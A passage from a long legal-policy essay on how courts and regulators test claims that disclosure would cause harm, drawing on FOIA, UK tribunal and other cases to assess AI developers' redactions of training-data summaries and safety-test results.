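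xAI made much the same mistake as the FBI did with its codes. It described a category of information that might be valuable and left the judge to assume that its own information was. Describing a secret in a public complaint would defeat the purpose, but courts regularly let companies file such details under seal. The vagueness also made it hard for xAI to explain why other companies had managed to comply. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

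Those summaries may have been easy to write because they contain so little. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners and data from users. The day after it sued, xAI published a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. If that is all the law requires, it would do little to harm xAI or benefit the public.

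xAI came closest with its argument about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and xAI wanted the judge to apply the strictest test. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied a more lenient one. Under that test the state still has to show that its law is no more extensive than necessary, and he had too little evidence to decide whether it was. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

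The company also argued that the law was too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how long a summary should be. PPC Land reports that the judge noticed how easily xAI used the word "dataset" in its own complaint. He found the evidence for this claim insufficient too.

xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the company still had not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal is only about the injunction, the rest of the case is on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

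The speech argument could matter more to other disclosure laws than the property argument, because xAI doesn't need a secret to win it. If the Ninth Circuit accepts it, developers could resist a duty to publish, and perhaps even a duty to explain their redactions, without proving that anything they want to withhold is valuable or dangerous.

### Two entries for the same redaction

Suppose that a developer has tested whether its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous bacterium, and has removed some of the results from its published report. It might explain the redaction like this:

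> Section 4, pages 31–38. Public safety. This section contains sensitive biological information that malicious actors could misuse to cause serious harm.

Or it might write this:

> We have withheld pages 33–34 of Section 4 for public safety. These pages contain the model's answers to three of our twelve test questions. Two outside microbiologists marked all twelve answers and found that nine only repeat standard textbooks. We have published those nine, along with all the questions and scores. The other three correct an error that, in the microbiologists' view, usually causes people without laboratory training to fail. The microbiologists searched the published literature for the correction in March 2026 and did not find it.

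The first entry would fit almost any redaction in a biology report. Nobody could prove it wrong, because malicious actors could misuse a school textbook too. The second makes claims that might be false. A requester's expert could find the correction in an old journal article, or argue that amateurs usually fail for some other reason. To write the second entry, the developer also had to go through the answers one at a time, and ended up withholding two pages instead of eight.

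The first entry might still satisfy SB 53. US chemical companies, by comparison, have to substantiate many of their secrecy claims to a regulator.

However, a would-be attacker could learn from the second entry that the published methods contain an error and that this model can correct it. If the law provided an adjudicator, a careful developer could leave that information out of the public version and give it only to the adjudicator.

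## Testing whether disclosure would cause harm

A claim that disclosure would cause harm is a prediction, even when the claimant explains it well. An adjudicator who read the longer entry about the bacterium test would still have to decide whether anyone was likely to use the three withheld answers, and how much damage that would cause. Most disclosure laws include a harm test as the legal standard for this decision, and the tests differ mostly in how likely the harm has to be.

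### Britain's three steps

The UK test comes from *Hogan and Oxford City Council v Information Commissioner*, a 2006 tribunal decision that the Court of Appeal later approved. A public body must identify the interest the exemption protects, show that disclosure would do it real damage, and show how likely that damage is.

Naming the interest that disclosure would harm stops a claimant from piling up unrelated worries to make a case. According to the ICO's guidance for public bodies, *The prejudice test*, a body that predicts damage to the UK's economy can't support the claim with arguments about diplomatic trouble. The Upper Tribunal's *Ecotricity Ltd v (1) IC (2) APHA* (2026) concerned an energy company that had asked the Animal and Plant Health Agency about a pig cull on a particular farm. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it held any records, predicting that an answer would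 discourage farmers from reporting disease, worry foreign buyers and hurt the farm's own sales. The lower tribunal thought that the agency had ranged "somewhat indiscriminately" over these interests. It concentrated on the farm's business and regarded harm to the wider industry as far more remote. Under the same rule, an AI developer making a hazard claim could not support it by arguing that publication would help its rivals.

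The body must then show that release would cause more than trivial damage. Hammersmith and Fulham council in London failed to do this when someone asked for its policy on towing away illegally parked cars. The council had already revealed which kinds of parking it targeted, but it withheld the detailed criteria because it believed drivers would use them to find places where they risked only a fine. The tribunal saw no evidence that drivers would do this, given the size of the fine, and any who would could already make an educated guess from what the council had released. Publishing the criteria might even reduce illegal parking, if drivers learned that towing was more likely than they had thought.

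Nobody can prove what a future release will cause, and the ICO doesn't expect proof. In a case about a list of empty homes in the London borough of Bexley, which criminals might have used, the tribunal called predicting the result "a speculative task" and extrapolated from the evidence it had. A public body still has to show a logical connection between release and harm, and its sincere belief that harm would follow isn't enough.

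The Commissioner is also sceptical of claims that the public would misunderstand the information. The Food Standards Agency once withheld a review of how long to cook burgers, partly because newspapers might sensationalise it and harm a company. The Commissioner replied that the agency could publish an explanation alongside the review. AI developers could make the same argument as the agency, since a model's raw score on a weapons test can look alarming out of context, but they too could usually publish an explanation with the score.

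In the last step, the body must choose between two levels of likelihood. If it claims that disclosure "would" cause harm, it must show a chance above 50%. If it claims only that disclosure "would be likely to" cause harm, it must show a "real and significant risk", which can be below 50%. Judges have described this lower level in ways that don't quite match. One judge wrote in 2003 of a "very significant and weighty chance", while a later tribunal required more than a "hypothetical or remote possibility". A 5% chance would probably meet the tribunal's description, but few people would call it weighty.

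If a body doesn't specify how likely the harm is, the lower level of likelihood normally applies. The higher level is worth claiming if the evidence supports it, because, as the ICO's *How should we apply the prejudice test* explains, more likely harm carries more weight when the body considers the public interest. Even if the risk on each occasion is small, the body may be able to show that harm is likely if there are many occasions.

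### Canada, the EU and the US

Canada's standard comes from a dispute in which the drug maker Merck Frosst objected to Health Canada's plan to release records about one of its medicines. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that a company in this position must show a "reasonable expectation of probable harm". According to the law firm Smart & Biggar's *Supreme Court clarifies access to information principles*, the risk must be "well beyond the merely possible or speculative", but despite the word "probable", the company need not prove that harm is more likely than not. Another firm, Blake, Cassels & Graydon (2012), notes that Health Canada had been too strict in demanding "immediate" and "clear" harm. Merck still lost because it had not met its burden of proof, the law firm Harper Grey reports.

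An EU institution that refuses access to a document generally has to show a risk that is "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical", as the Court of Justice put it in *Sweden and Turco v Council* (2008). This test sets no minimum probability. When the claimed risk is to public security, the EU courts also give the institution wide discretion and intervene mainly when it has made an obvious error.

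For decades, US agencies could withhold anything that fell within an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, even if releasing it would do no harm. Congress thought agencies were overusing the exemptions, so in 2016 it required them to foresee harm from releasing information before they could withhold it under an exemption.

The D.C. Circuit's *RCFP v. FBI* (2021) gave the rule some force. News organisations had asked for records about FBI agents who posed as journalists. The FBI and the Justice Department withheld emails, draft slides, factual corrections and drafts of an inspector general's report, mostly on the ground that officials need privacy to discuss decisions. The FBI's main evidence of harm for all the documents it withheld on that ground was two paragraphs in which an FBI official predicted that officials would be less candid if others might read their early thoughts. The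 same official had sworn to almost the same sentences in 2008, eight years before Congress wrote the rule.

The judges required the government to explain concretely how disclosure "would", rather than "could", damage discussions of the kind at issue. It had not done so for the drafts of the inspector general's report, so it could not withhold them on that evidence. The FBI's statements about its emails were no better, but the judges let it withhold them. The emails concerned how the FBI's director should respond to a public controversy over undercover tactics, and the judges thought the context made the sensitivity of that discussion plain. They were probably right, but they supplied part of the explanation that the FBI was supposed to give.

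The case then went back to the trial court, where the judge found the declarations of harm sufficient and ruled for the government, according to the Justice Department's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). As with the FBI's codes in *King*, a claimant that fails the test may get another chance.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Jason Leopold v. DOJ*, the 2016 rule does not cover information that another statute keeps secret. *Court opinion issued July 12, 2021* (Blutstein, 2021) reports a ruling that the rule did not apply to the exemption for law-enforcement techniques either.

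This table orders the tests from least to most demanding. Only the UK's "would" test has a numerical threshold, so the order of the others is a matter of judgement. The table includes FOIA's Exemption 7(F), which protects law-enforcement records whose release might physically endanger someone.

| Test | What the claimant must show | Rough place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| US, Exemption 7(F) | Release "could reasonably be expected to endanger" someone | Low, and lower still when judges defer |
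| EU | A risk that is foreseeable and not purely hypothetical | Above zero, with no stated minimum |
| UK, "would be likely to" | A real and significant risk | Can be well below 50% |
| Canada | A risk well beyond the merely possible | Below 50% is enough |
| US, 2016 rule | The agency reasonably foresees that release "would" do harm | Likely, with no figure |
| UK, "would" | Harm is more probable than not | Above 50% |

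### How much harm disclosure adds

All these tests are rough ways of estimating one quantity:

> added harm = (chance of harm with disclosure − chance of harm without it) × severity

The tribunal in the towing case reasoned along these lines, though adjudicators don't put it in these terms. It considered what drivers could already guess, which affects how likely harm is without disclosure. It also accepted that publication might reduce illegal parking, in which case disclosure would reduce harm.

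Suppose vandals break into 20 of a council's 1,000 empty homes each year, doing £10,000 of damage each time, and would break into 35 if the council published a list of the homes. Publishing the list would raise each home's yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 3.5%. That increase of 1.5 percentage points, multiplied by £10,000, is £150 of added harm per home a year, or £150,000 for all of them.

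A council that mentioned only the risk after disclosure would put the damage at £350,000, but £200,000 of that would happen even if it published nothing, so disclosure adds £150,000. Claimants often make this mistake, sometimes unintentionally, because it is easy to confuse a description of how a criminal could use a document with a description of the extra risk from publishing it.

Now suppose that a website already lists the same homes and there are already 35 break-ins a year. An official copy might cause one extra break-in every ten years. Each home's yearly chance of a break-in would rise from 3.5% to 3.51%, and the added harm would be £1 per home, or £1,000 in total. The empty homes are in more danger than in the first version, but there is almost no case for secrecy because the official copy adds so little to that danger. The nine textbook answers in the bacterium example would score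 close to zero for the same reason.

Disclosing information that is already public might still cause some harm. In *Ecotricity*, press reports had named the farm's owner, drone footage of the cull was on YouTube, and a company spokesman had commented on it. The lower tribunal still held that being in the public domain is "a question of degree". It reasoned that someone with background knowledge could identify the farm, but an official answer about the disease investigation would give the public more information. The Upper Tribunal agreed and dismissed the appeal.

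Official confirmation of information that is already public can add to reputational harm, since a supermarket will take a government statement more seriously than a video. It matters less for dangerous instructions, because a recipe for an explosive works no matter who posted it. But if ten recipes were circulating and only one worked, confirmation could help an attacker pick the right one. A claimant can also use the mosaic argument, that harmless fragments become harmful once someone pieces them together.

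The formula also exposes a weakness in the legal tests, which assess likelihood and severity separately. As Solicitors Journal explains, the damage in the UK only has to be more than trivial. A 40% chance of losing a small contract could therefore pass, while a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a release would kill 5,000 people might fail as too remote, even though it averages one death every two years.

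Claims about catastrophic misuse of AI are mostly of this second sort. An adjudicator who applied the ordinary threshold literally could order the release of something very dangerous. But if any chance of harm is enough when the predicted disaster is large, a claimant can win by describing a larger disaster. It is sensible to accept a lower probability when the stakes are higher, but to be at least as strict as usual about the causal link. American courts have accepted lower probabilities in cases about physical danger, but they have not really been as strict about the causal link.

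### Explosives in Puget Sound

Glen Milner lived near a naval base in Washington state where the US Navy stores weapons and ammunition. In 2003 and 2004, he asked for the data and maps the Navy used to calculate how far apart to keep its explosives, because he wanted to know whether his community was in danger. Some of the maps show the effects of a hypothetical explosion. The Navy refused, arguing that the maps would show an attacker where to strike.

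The exemption the Navy relied on covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". It originally applied to routine personnel matters such as lunch breaks, but in 1981 the D.C. Circuit stretched it to cover internal documents whose release would significantly risk helping people break the law. Several other courts followed.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the Navy could not withhold explosives maps under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for personnel rules. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel" refers to human resources, which the maps have nothing to do with. The justices had "no reason to doubt" the Navy's view that releasing the maps would be dangerous, but they ruled against it because Congress had not written an exemption for that danger. They suggested that the government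 classify such material, use a different exemption or ask Congress for a new one.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the older reading had worked well for thirty years. Without it, he saw no obvious protection for information such as building plans, safe combinations and computer passwords. The majority doubted that it had worked so well. It noted that the Forest Service had used the exemption to withhold the locations of bird nests, and cited figures from the campaign group Public Citizen, according to which use of this exemption rose 344% between 1998 and 2006, while use of all exemptions rose 83%. The rise doesn't prove abuse, since agencies had new reasons to worry about security after September 2001, and the justices accepted that many of the refusals were proper.

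Milner never got the maps. In December 2011 Congress let the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information" if the public interest in release doesn't outweigh the danger. The following June, a senior Pentagon official found that the maps qualified. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*, the trial court indicated it would probably agree, and Milner settled. The Navy paid more than $75,000 of his legal costs and released about twenty more pages and the full text of some documents it had previously redacted.

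With those pages and publicly available maps of the depot, Milner got a better idea of the hazards. His lawyer said they had found what they were looking for, though in a different format. If so, a patient attacker could have done much the same, and releasing the official maps would have added less danger than the Navy predicted, though it could still have added some, because a finished map saves work and removes doubt. No court examined the point, because the Supreme Court didn't need to and the law changed before the trial court could.

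### Flood maps and a phone shutdown

After *Milner*, the government shifted many security claims to Exemption 7(F). The agency that manages two dams on the Rio Grande was already in court over a request from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit group that thought the dams were badly run. The agency withheld maps showing which areas would flood if either dam broke and how long the water would take to arrive.

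Writing for the appeals court in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, Kavanaugh (2014) accepted that the maps could help terrorists choose the more damaging target or decide whether an attack was worth the trouble. The agency had only to show that it had "reasonably estimated" that someone could misuse the information, and did not need concrete evidence in every case.

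In this case, there was some concrete evidence. The Department of Homeland Security had issued an alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up one of the dams, and according to the alert, traffickers had warned some residents to leave. Kavanaugh thought this confirmed common sense. But the alert is evidence that the dam was already a target, and the alleged plotters had picked it without the maps. It helps us estimate the chance of an attack, but it is very little help in estimating how much the maps would add to that chance. A better argument would have been that the maps could help an attacker time the flood or choose between the dams. The court could then have compared the maps with what anyone can learn from an ordinary map of the valley.

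The opinion also includes no estimate of how secrecy might harm people downstream. PEER complained that the agency was withholding more than 75 maps although outside reviews had found that both dams urgently needed repair. Residents who know how soon the water would reach them can plan an escape. Publishing the maps might therefore make an attack slightly more likely but any collapse less deadly, and an estimate of the harm from disclosure should include both effects.

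The phone case involved a longer chain of guesses. The Department of Homeland Security has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, such as when someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the procedure in 2012. The department first said it couldn't find any such document. It then found the document, but released little more than a sentence, some headings and the title of an appendix.

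The Department of Homeland Security predicted that a criminal who read the full shutdown procedure could learn how officials verify a request, impersonate one of them and keep the network running long enough to set off a bomb. EPIC called this a "speculative risk to unidentified persons near a nonexistent bomb at an indeterminate date". The trial judge ordered the department to release the procedure because it had not precisely identified the people in danger. The judge followed a decision by a federal appeals court in New York, which had refused to let the Defense Department withhold photographs of prisoner abuse because of a general danger to soldiers and civilians in two countries.

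In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015), the D.C. Circuit reversed the trial judge. Exemption 7(F) protects "any individual", and the court saw no reason to limit that to people the agency can identify in advance. It sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the department could release parts of the document.

The court had the stronger argument. It would be odd to protect a document that endangers one named person but not one that endangers a whole city, and most hazard claims about AI would fail if the claimant had to list the victims. But the New York judges reasonably worried that a risk that is negligible for each person can look serious once the group is large enough. The formula lets a claimant count everyone who might be hurt, but the claimant still has to show that disclosure would raise the danger to them.

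The court paid much less attention to how likely the predicted harm was. For the department's prediction to come true, someone has to plant a phone-triggered bomb, officials have to find out in time, they have to order a shutdown, and the bomber has to get around it using something he learned from the document. If each step had a one-in-ten chance, the whole sequence would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A risk that small might justify hiding the verification steps, which are of little use to an honest reader, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the questions officials must answer before they cut off a city's phones. EPIC told the Supreme Court that the telecoms regulator had warned that the shutdowns themselves could be dangerous, but the justices declined to hear the case.

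### Should judges believe the prediction?

In both cases, the wording of Exemption 7(F) set a low threshold, and the judges deferred to the agency on whether it had met it. Kavanaugh combined these two points and concluded that agencies will "ordinarily" succeed in withholding documents about critical infrastructure, such as blueprints and maps. For such documents, the test therefore does little to separate good claims from bad ones.

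When courts defer to officials, they usually argue that officials know more about threats than judges do. That argument is strongest when an official knows which missing detail is stopping an attacker. Release is also permanent, for companies as well as governments. York University's *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd v Minister of Health*, a commentary on the Canadian case, notes that a company can suffer irreparable harm if a government releases its information by mistake. Leaning towards secrecy is therefore reasonable in a close case.

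But that argument for deference applies only to close cases, and deference keeps judges from finding out which cases are close. Officials have also overclaimed. Some called information about birds' nests an internal personnel matter, and others swore to the same paragraph about candour before and after Congress changed the law. Even if they were sincere, they were not carefully estimating danger.

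The predictions also rarely get tested. If the court upholds a refusal, nobody learns whether release would have done any damage. One of the few checks comes from cases where the information got out anyway. In 1971 the US government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and predicted grave damage to national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had seen no trace of a threat from the publication. One failed prediction doesn't show that most of them fail, but untested predictions don't deserve much deference.

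Experts also change their minds, as US biosecurity advisers did within months over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, and they make mistakes that outsiders could catch. In explaining why the phone procedure exists, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the London bombers of 2005 used mobile phones to set off their explosives remotely. In fact, they were suicide bombers who set off the bombs by hand. The error probably didn't change the ruling, since a phone can trigger a bomb, but anyone with access to a newspaper archive could have corrected it.

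A judge can defer to an agency on who the attackers are and what they want, which outsiders can't easily check, and still require evidence of what those attackers could already learn from public sources. The requester can supply some of that evidence without seeing the secret, by collecting what others have published on the subject. In the flood-map case, such a search would have addressed the main gap in the government's argument.

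There is less reason to trust a company in the same way. American judges defer on national security to government officials, who have access to intelligence and no product to sell. Merck had commercial reasons for secrecy, and Canada's courts required it to prove in the ordinary way that disclosure would cause harm, which it failed to do. An AI developer that claims disclosure would be hazardous is in much the same position as Merck.

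## Inspecting the secret in private

An adjudicator who doubts a prediction of harm can ask to read the document. In an in-camera review, the judge, tribunal or regulator inspects the disputed material in private, without showing it to the requester. American judges often decline to do this, even though it seems the obvious answer when only one side has read the document. In the best-known case, the Supreme Court accepted a secrecy claim about an accident report that no judge had read.

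### The bomber report

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The three civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused. Its chief lawyer swore that handing over the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything that wasn't classified.

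The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*, the Air Force refused to show him anything, maintaining that the decision belonged to the government and not to judges. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the government's negligence as proved and gave judgment for the widows. An appeals court agreed.

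The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges can't abandon control over evidence to the "caprice of executive officers", but he also thought that too much probing could expose the secret. He concluded that a judge should not insist on reading a document, even alone, once the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that it would reveal military secrets. The plane had been testing secret equipment, which the report probably mentioned. The widows had also turned down the chance to question the crew, which made their need for the report seem weaker.

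Vinson noted that nothing suggested the equipment had caused the crash. This should have made him wonder how much of the report was about the equipment and whether the Air Force could have cut those passages and released the rest.

The Air Force later declassified the report, and in 2000 a daughter of one of the dead civilians came across a copy for sale online. The ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* reports that the report held no secrets but contained signs of negligence. The Air Force had not made engine changes that its own orders required to prevent fires.

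The families went back to court and alleged fraud. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant to protect details of the B-29 and its mission, not just the secret equipment. That is possible, since facts about a bomber still in service could have interested the Soviet Union in 1950, even if they look harmless now. But Kirkpatrick could have considered that argument while reading the report. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher thinks the Supreme Court should have either ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report privately, according to *In the Name of National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists note on his book about the case.

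*Reynolds* still governs ordinary lawsuits in which the US government claims that evidence is a state secret. FOIA has its own rule.

### When American judges look

FOIA lets a judge examine the disputed records in private. In 1973, in a case about a request by members of Congress for a report on nuclear testing in Alaska, the Supreme Court held that this power didn't extend to classified records. Congress overturned the decision the next year (Perlin 2020, *Defense and Deference*). According to a congressional report on the change, private inspection "will plainly be necessary and appropriate" in many cases, but judges should give substantial weight to an agency's sworn statements and let the government make its case through them before asking for the documents.

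According to the Department of Justice, judges continued to rely routinely on sworn statements for the first few years. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit encouraged them to inspect the documents themselves, and some inspected a great many. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* mentions a judge who reviewed 340 classified documents in 1981 and another who took on several cartons of them in 1980.

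Many courts later went back to ruling on the sworn statements alone, as long as these were specific and uncontradicted. By 1999 the federal appeals court in New York was calling private inspection "the exception, not the rule". Schulhofer thinks this almost restores the law that Congress rejected, and he has a point, because requesters can hardly contradict a statement about a document they have never seen.

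Judges are most likely to inspect withheld material when an agency has explained its withholding badly. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* describes a dispute over videos in which the agency first said one withheld portion was outside the scope of the request, then said it was within it. The judge had already given the agency several chances to fix its statements, and ordered it to hand over the videos. Evidence of bad faith will probably also persuade a judge to look. A judge may decline because the file is large, which is reasonable for seventeen cabinets of personnel reports but not for two pages of an AI model's answers.

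The judge normally receives the complete text. By the time of *Cable News Network Inc. v. Fed. Bureau of Investigation* (2021), the FBI had released nearly all of former director James Comey's memos about his meetings with President Trump, and only 24 small redactions were still in dispute. The judge had ordered the FBI to give him the unredacted memos, so he could read each missing phrase in context.

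However, reading the text often isn't enough. Judge David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit wrote in 2023 of a "recurring problem" in which a judge can't tell from either the public statements or the withheld record why the record is exempt. A list of dinner guests looks harmless unless the judge knows that one of them was an informant. The agency can explain this in a sealed statement that only the judge reads. In *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service*, a 1979 case about intercepted communications, the D.C. Circuit approved of such statements, but on the basis that the trial judge had created "as complete a public record as is possible". It noted that a judge could release the sealed statement too if nothing in it proved sensitive.

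Sealed statements are useful when the judge reads them alongside the document, but some courts have accepted them instead of it. In those cases, the judge never sees the allegedly dangerous material, and the requester doesn't get even a description of it.

### Regulators who can demand the file

In Britain, the regulator can inspect disputed documents itself, so requesters don't need to persuade a judge to do it. Section 51 of the Freedom of Information Act lets the regulator serve an information notice ordering a public body to hand over whatever the regulator needs to decide a complaint. The main exception is for legal advice about the body's own duties under the Act. If the body ignores the notice, the regulator can refer the matter to the High Court, which can treat the refusal as contempt.

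Those powers apply to public bodies. A European ruling from 2025 requires something similar of companies, though only for one kind of information. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit as too weak. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, says that her credit score was good.

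The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information. When she tried to enforce the ruling, another court had to decide what the company must tell her, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result. Just sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it.

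Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides how much she may see. The court also held that EU law forbids rules like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

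SB 53 does the reverse and lets the developer decide for itself. But the ruling protects people when a computer has used their personal data to make a decision about them. It gives no rights to someone who wants to read the redacted part of a developer's biological weapons test.

The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), points out that the judgment leaves open how much a company must hand over and what safeguards the authority must have in place. CMS worries that this uncertainty may deter companies from invoking trade secrecy at all. That would be a good result for weak claims, because a company that calls an ordinary scoring formula a secret might rather explain it to the customer than let a regulator see how ordinary it is. A company with a real secret has more reason to worry, so the EU should settle the safeguards.

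### Leaving the room

Inspection by a regulator or a judge still leaves out the person who asked for the information. British tribunals can hold a closed session, a part of the hearing that excludes the requester and usually the requester's lawyer.

Jonathan Browning, a Bloomberg journalist, asked the UK's business department in 2008 which companies had applied for licences to export to Iran. The department refused, citing confidentiality and the companies' commercial interests. The Information Commissioner ordered it to release the names, and the department appealed. Before the hearing, the department showed the Commissioner some material that Browning couldn't see, and the Commissioner then sided with the department.

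The tribunal heard general evidence in public and then sent Browning and his barrister, Philip Coppel, out of the room. Two businessmen who exported legally to Iran testified that big British banks had dropped them because of this trade and that their businesses had faced closure. The tribunal found the evidence of harm "entirely compelling" and ruled for the department.

Coppel had asked to stay and had offered to promise not to tell his client what he heard. The tribunal accepted that he would keep the promise, but still refused. It relied on an earlier case brought by an animal-rights group, in which a judge had listed the ways that a lawyer might give a secret away by accident:

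- a slip of the tongue, or an expression on the lawyer's face;
- a change in the lawyer's questions or advice after seeing the material;
- a store of secret knowledge that the lawyer builds up over many cases for the same campaign group.

He also asked what should happen to requesters without lawyers. If a barrister may see the document after promising to keep it secret, it is hard to explain why a trustworthy requester who makes the same promise may not.

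In *Browning v Information Commissioner* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion of a requester and their lawyer from a closed session. A tribunal may exclude both unless it needs the lawyer's help to test the secret evidence and give proper reasons. It must be as open as it can about why it is closing the session, and afterwards disclose as much as possible of what happened so that the lawyer can still argue about it.

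The tribunal in Browning's case did this fairly well. Its public decision described the lost bank accounts, the refused payments and the fear of American sanctions, and left out only the witnesses' names and the nature of their businesses. Other tribunals write a second set of reasons that the requester can't read. In *Davies v The Information Commissioner* (2019), an Upper Tribunal case, the lower tribunal had held a closed session but given only open reasons. In another case, the Upper Tribunal suggested that tribunals should end every closed session by discussing with those present what they could make public.

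*Browning* still has a serious problem. The judge in the animal-rights case had been reassured partly because the Commissioner's barrister stays in the room and can test the public body's evidence. But in Browning's case the Commissioner was by then supporting the department, so nobody in the closed session had the job of arguing for release. The tribunal said it tested the evidence "with some care", and it may have done. *Freedom of Information and Closed Proceedings* (2014) reports that the applicants sent in 92 responses about disclosure, of which fifty-two objected and forty agreed, at least on conditions. Coppel could have asked the two exporters the obvious question of whether their troubles were likely to affect the forty who had agreed. Browning had seen only "four or five" of the responses, retyped and without names.

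### Other people who could look

A tribunal that won't admit the requester's lawyer can, in principle, appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret material and argues for the excluded party. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security. The judge in the animal-rights case thought a few information disputes might need one despite the expense. A special advocate could have argued for Browning in the closed session, but would have had to guess which points Browning could answer.

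Schulhofer (2013), in *Oversight of National Security Secrecy in the United States*, compares several American procedures for reviewing official secrecy. He finds the fullest argument between the two sides in criminal cases that involve classified evidence, where lawyers with security clearance can represent the defendant. The government accepts this because it may have to drop the charges if it withholds something the defence needs. Vinson recognised this in *Reynolds* and held that the government didn't face the same consequence when it was the one being sued. An agency that refuses a FOIA request also loses very little, as does an AI developer that redacts a page.

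A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In the 1980s, the *Washington Post* asked for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The judge appointed a lawyer with intelligence experience to help him review about 2,000 documents, and the D.C. Circuit allowed it. Such an expert helps make up for the judge's lack of time and knowledge, but the requester still has to rely on other people to ask the right questions.

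### An expert for the defence

Disclosure went further in a New Jersey murder case, where a defense expert was given the secret. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017, some of the DNA from the guns was too mixed or too scarce for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. The program linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask.

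New Jersey courts had never accepted evidence from TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether it was reliable. The main witness, the co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, testified for two days. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, which the company considered a trade secret, and the judge denied the request.

The company was willing to allow an inspection on strict terms. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett* summarises the objections of the defence expert, the engineer Nathaniel Adams. He said the terms would prevent him from running the code, documenting his inspection properly or emailing other specialists about what he found, and would make him automatically liable for any breach. He doubted that any expert would agree to them.

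In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to the code and the records of its development under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021) explains that the defence expert would have to swear secrecy but could test the program. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote. To get this access, a defendant must first show a particular need, and the trial judge has to consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, and how well an order could protect the company.

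The findings of earlier inspections impressed the judges. Their state's highest court had once ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its code, and outside reviewers found significant errors. In New York City, a review showed that another DNA program, used in thousands of prosecutions, didn't work as intended. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) disputed this example, saying that some of the briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly.

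*Pickett* and *Browning* can be reconciled because the two men wanted different things. Browning wanted to publish the names, so showing them to his side before the ruling would have risked giving him the information in dispute. Pickett wanted to test evidence that the state had chosen to use against him, and he didn't need to publish the code. A protective order was also easier in *Pickett* because the code was a trade secret, which the company needed to keep from competitors, and a defence expert isn't normally a competitor.

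AI safety reports fall somewhere between the two. Most readers who want to see a redacted passage want it made public. But much of their interest is in whether the developer's test was any good, and an outside expert could judge that without the passage being published.

### Does looking change the result?

*[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) was the first statistical study of American FOIA cases about national security, covering rulings from the federal trial court in Washington and from appeals courts. According to Perlin, its main finding is that requesters won fully or partly in only six of 163 trial-court decisions between 1974 and 2012, or 3.7%. In the University of Chicago Law School interview *Tom Ginsburg on “[Dis-]informing the People’s Discretion”*, Ginsburg accepted a success rate of 5 to 6%.

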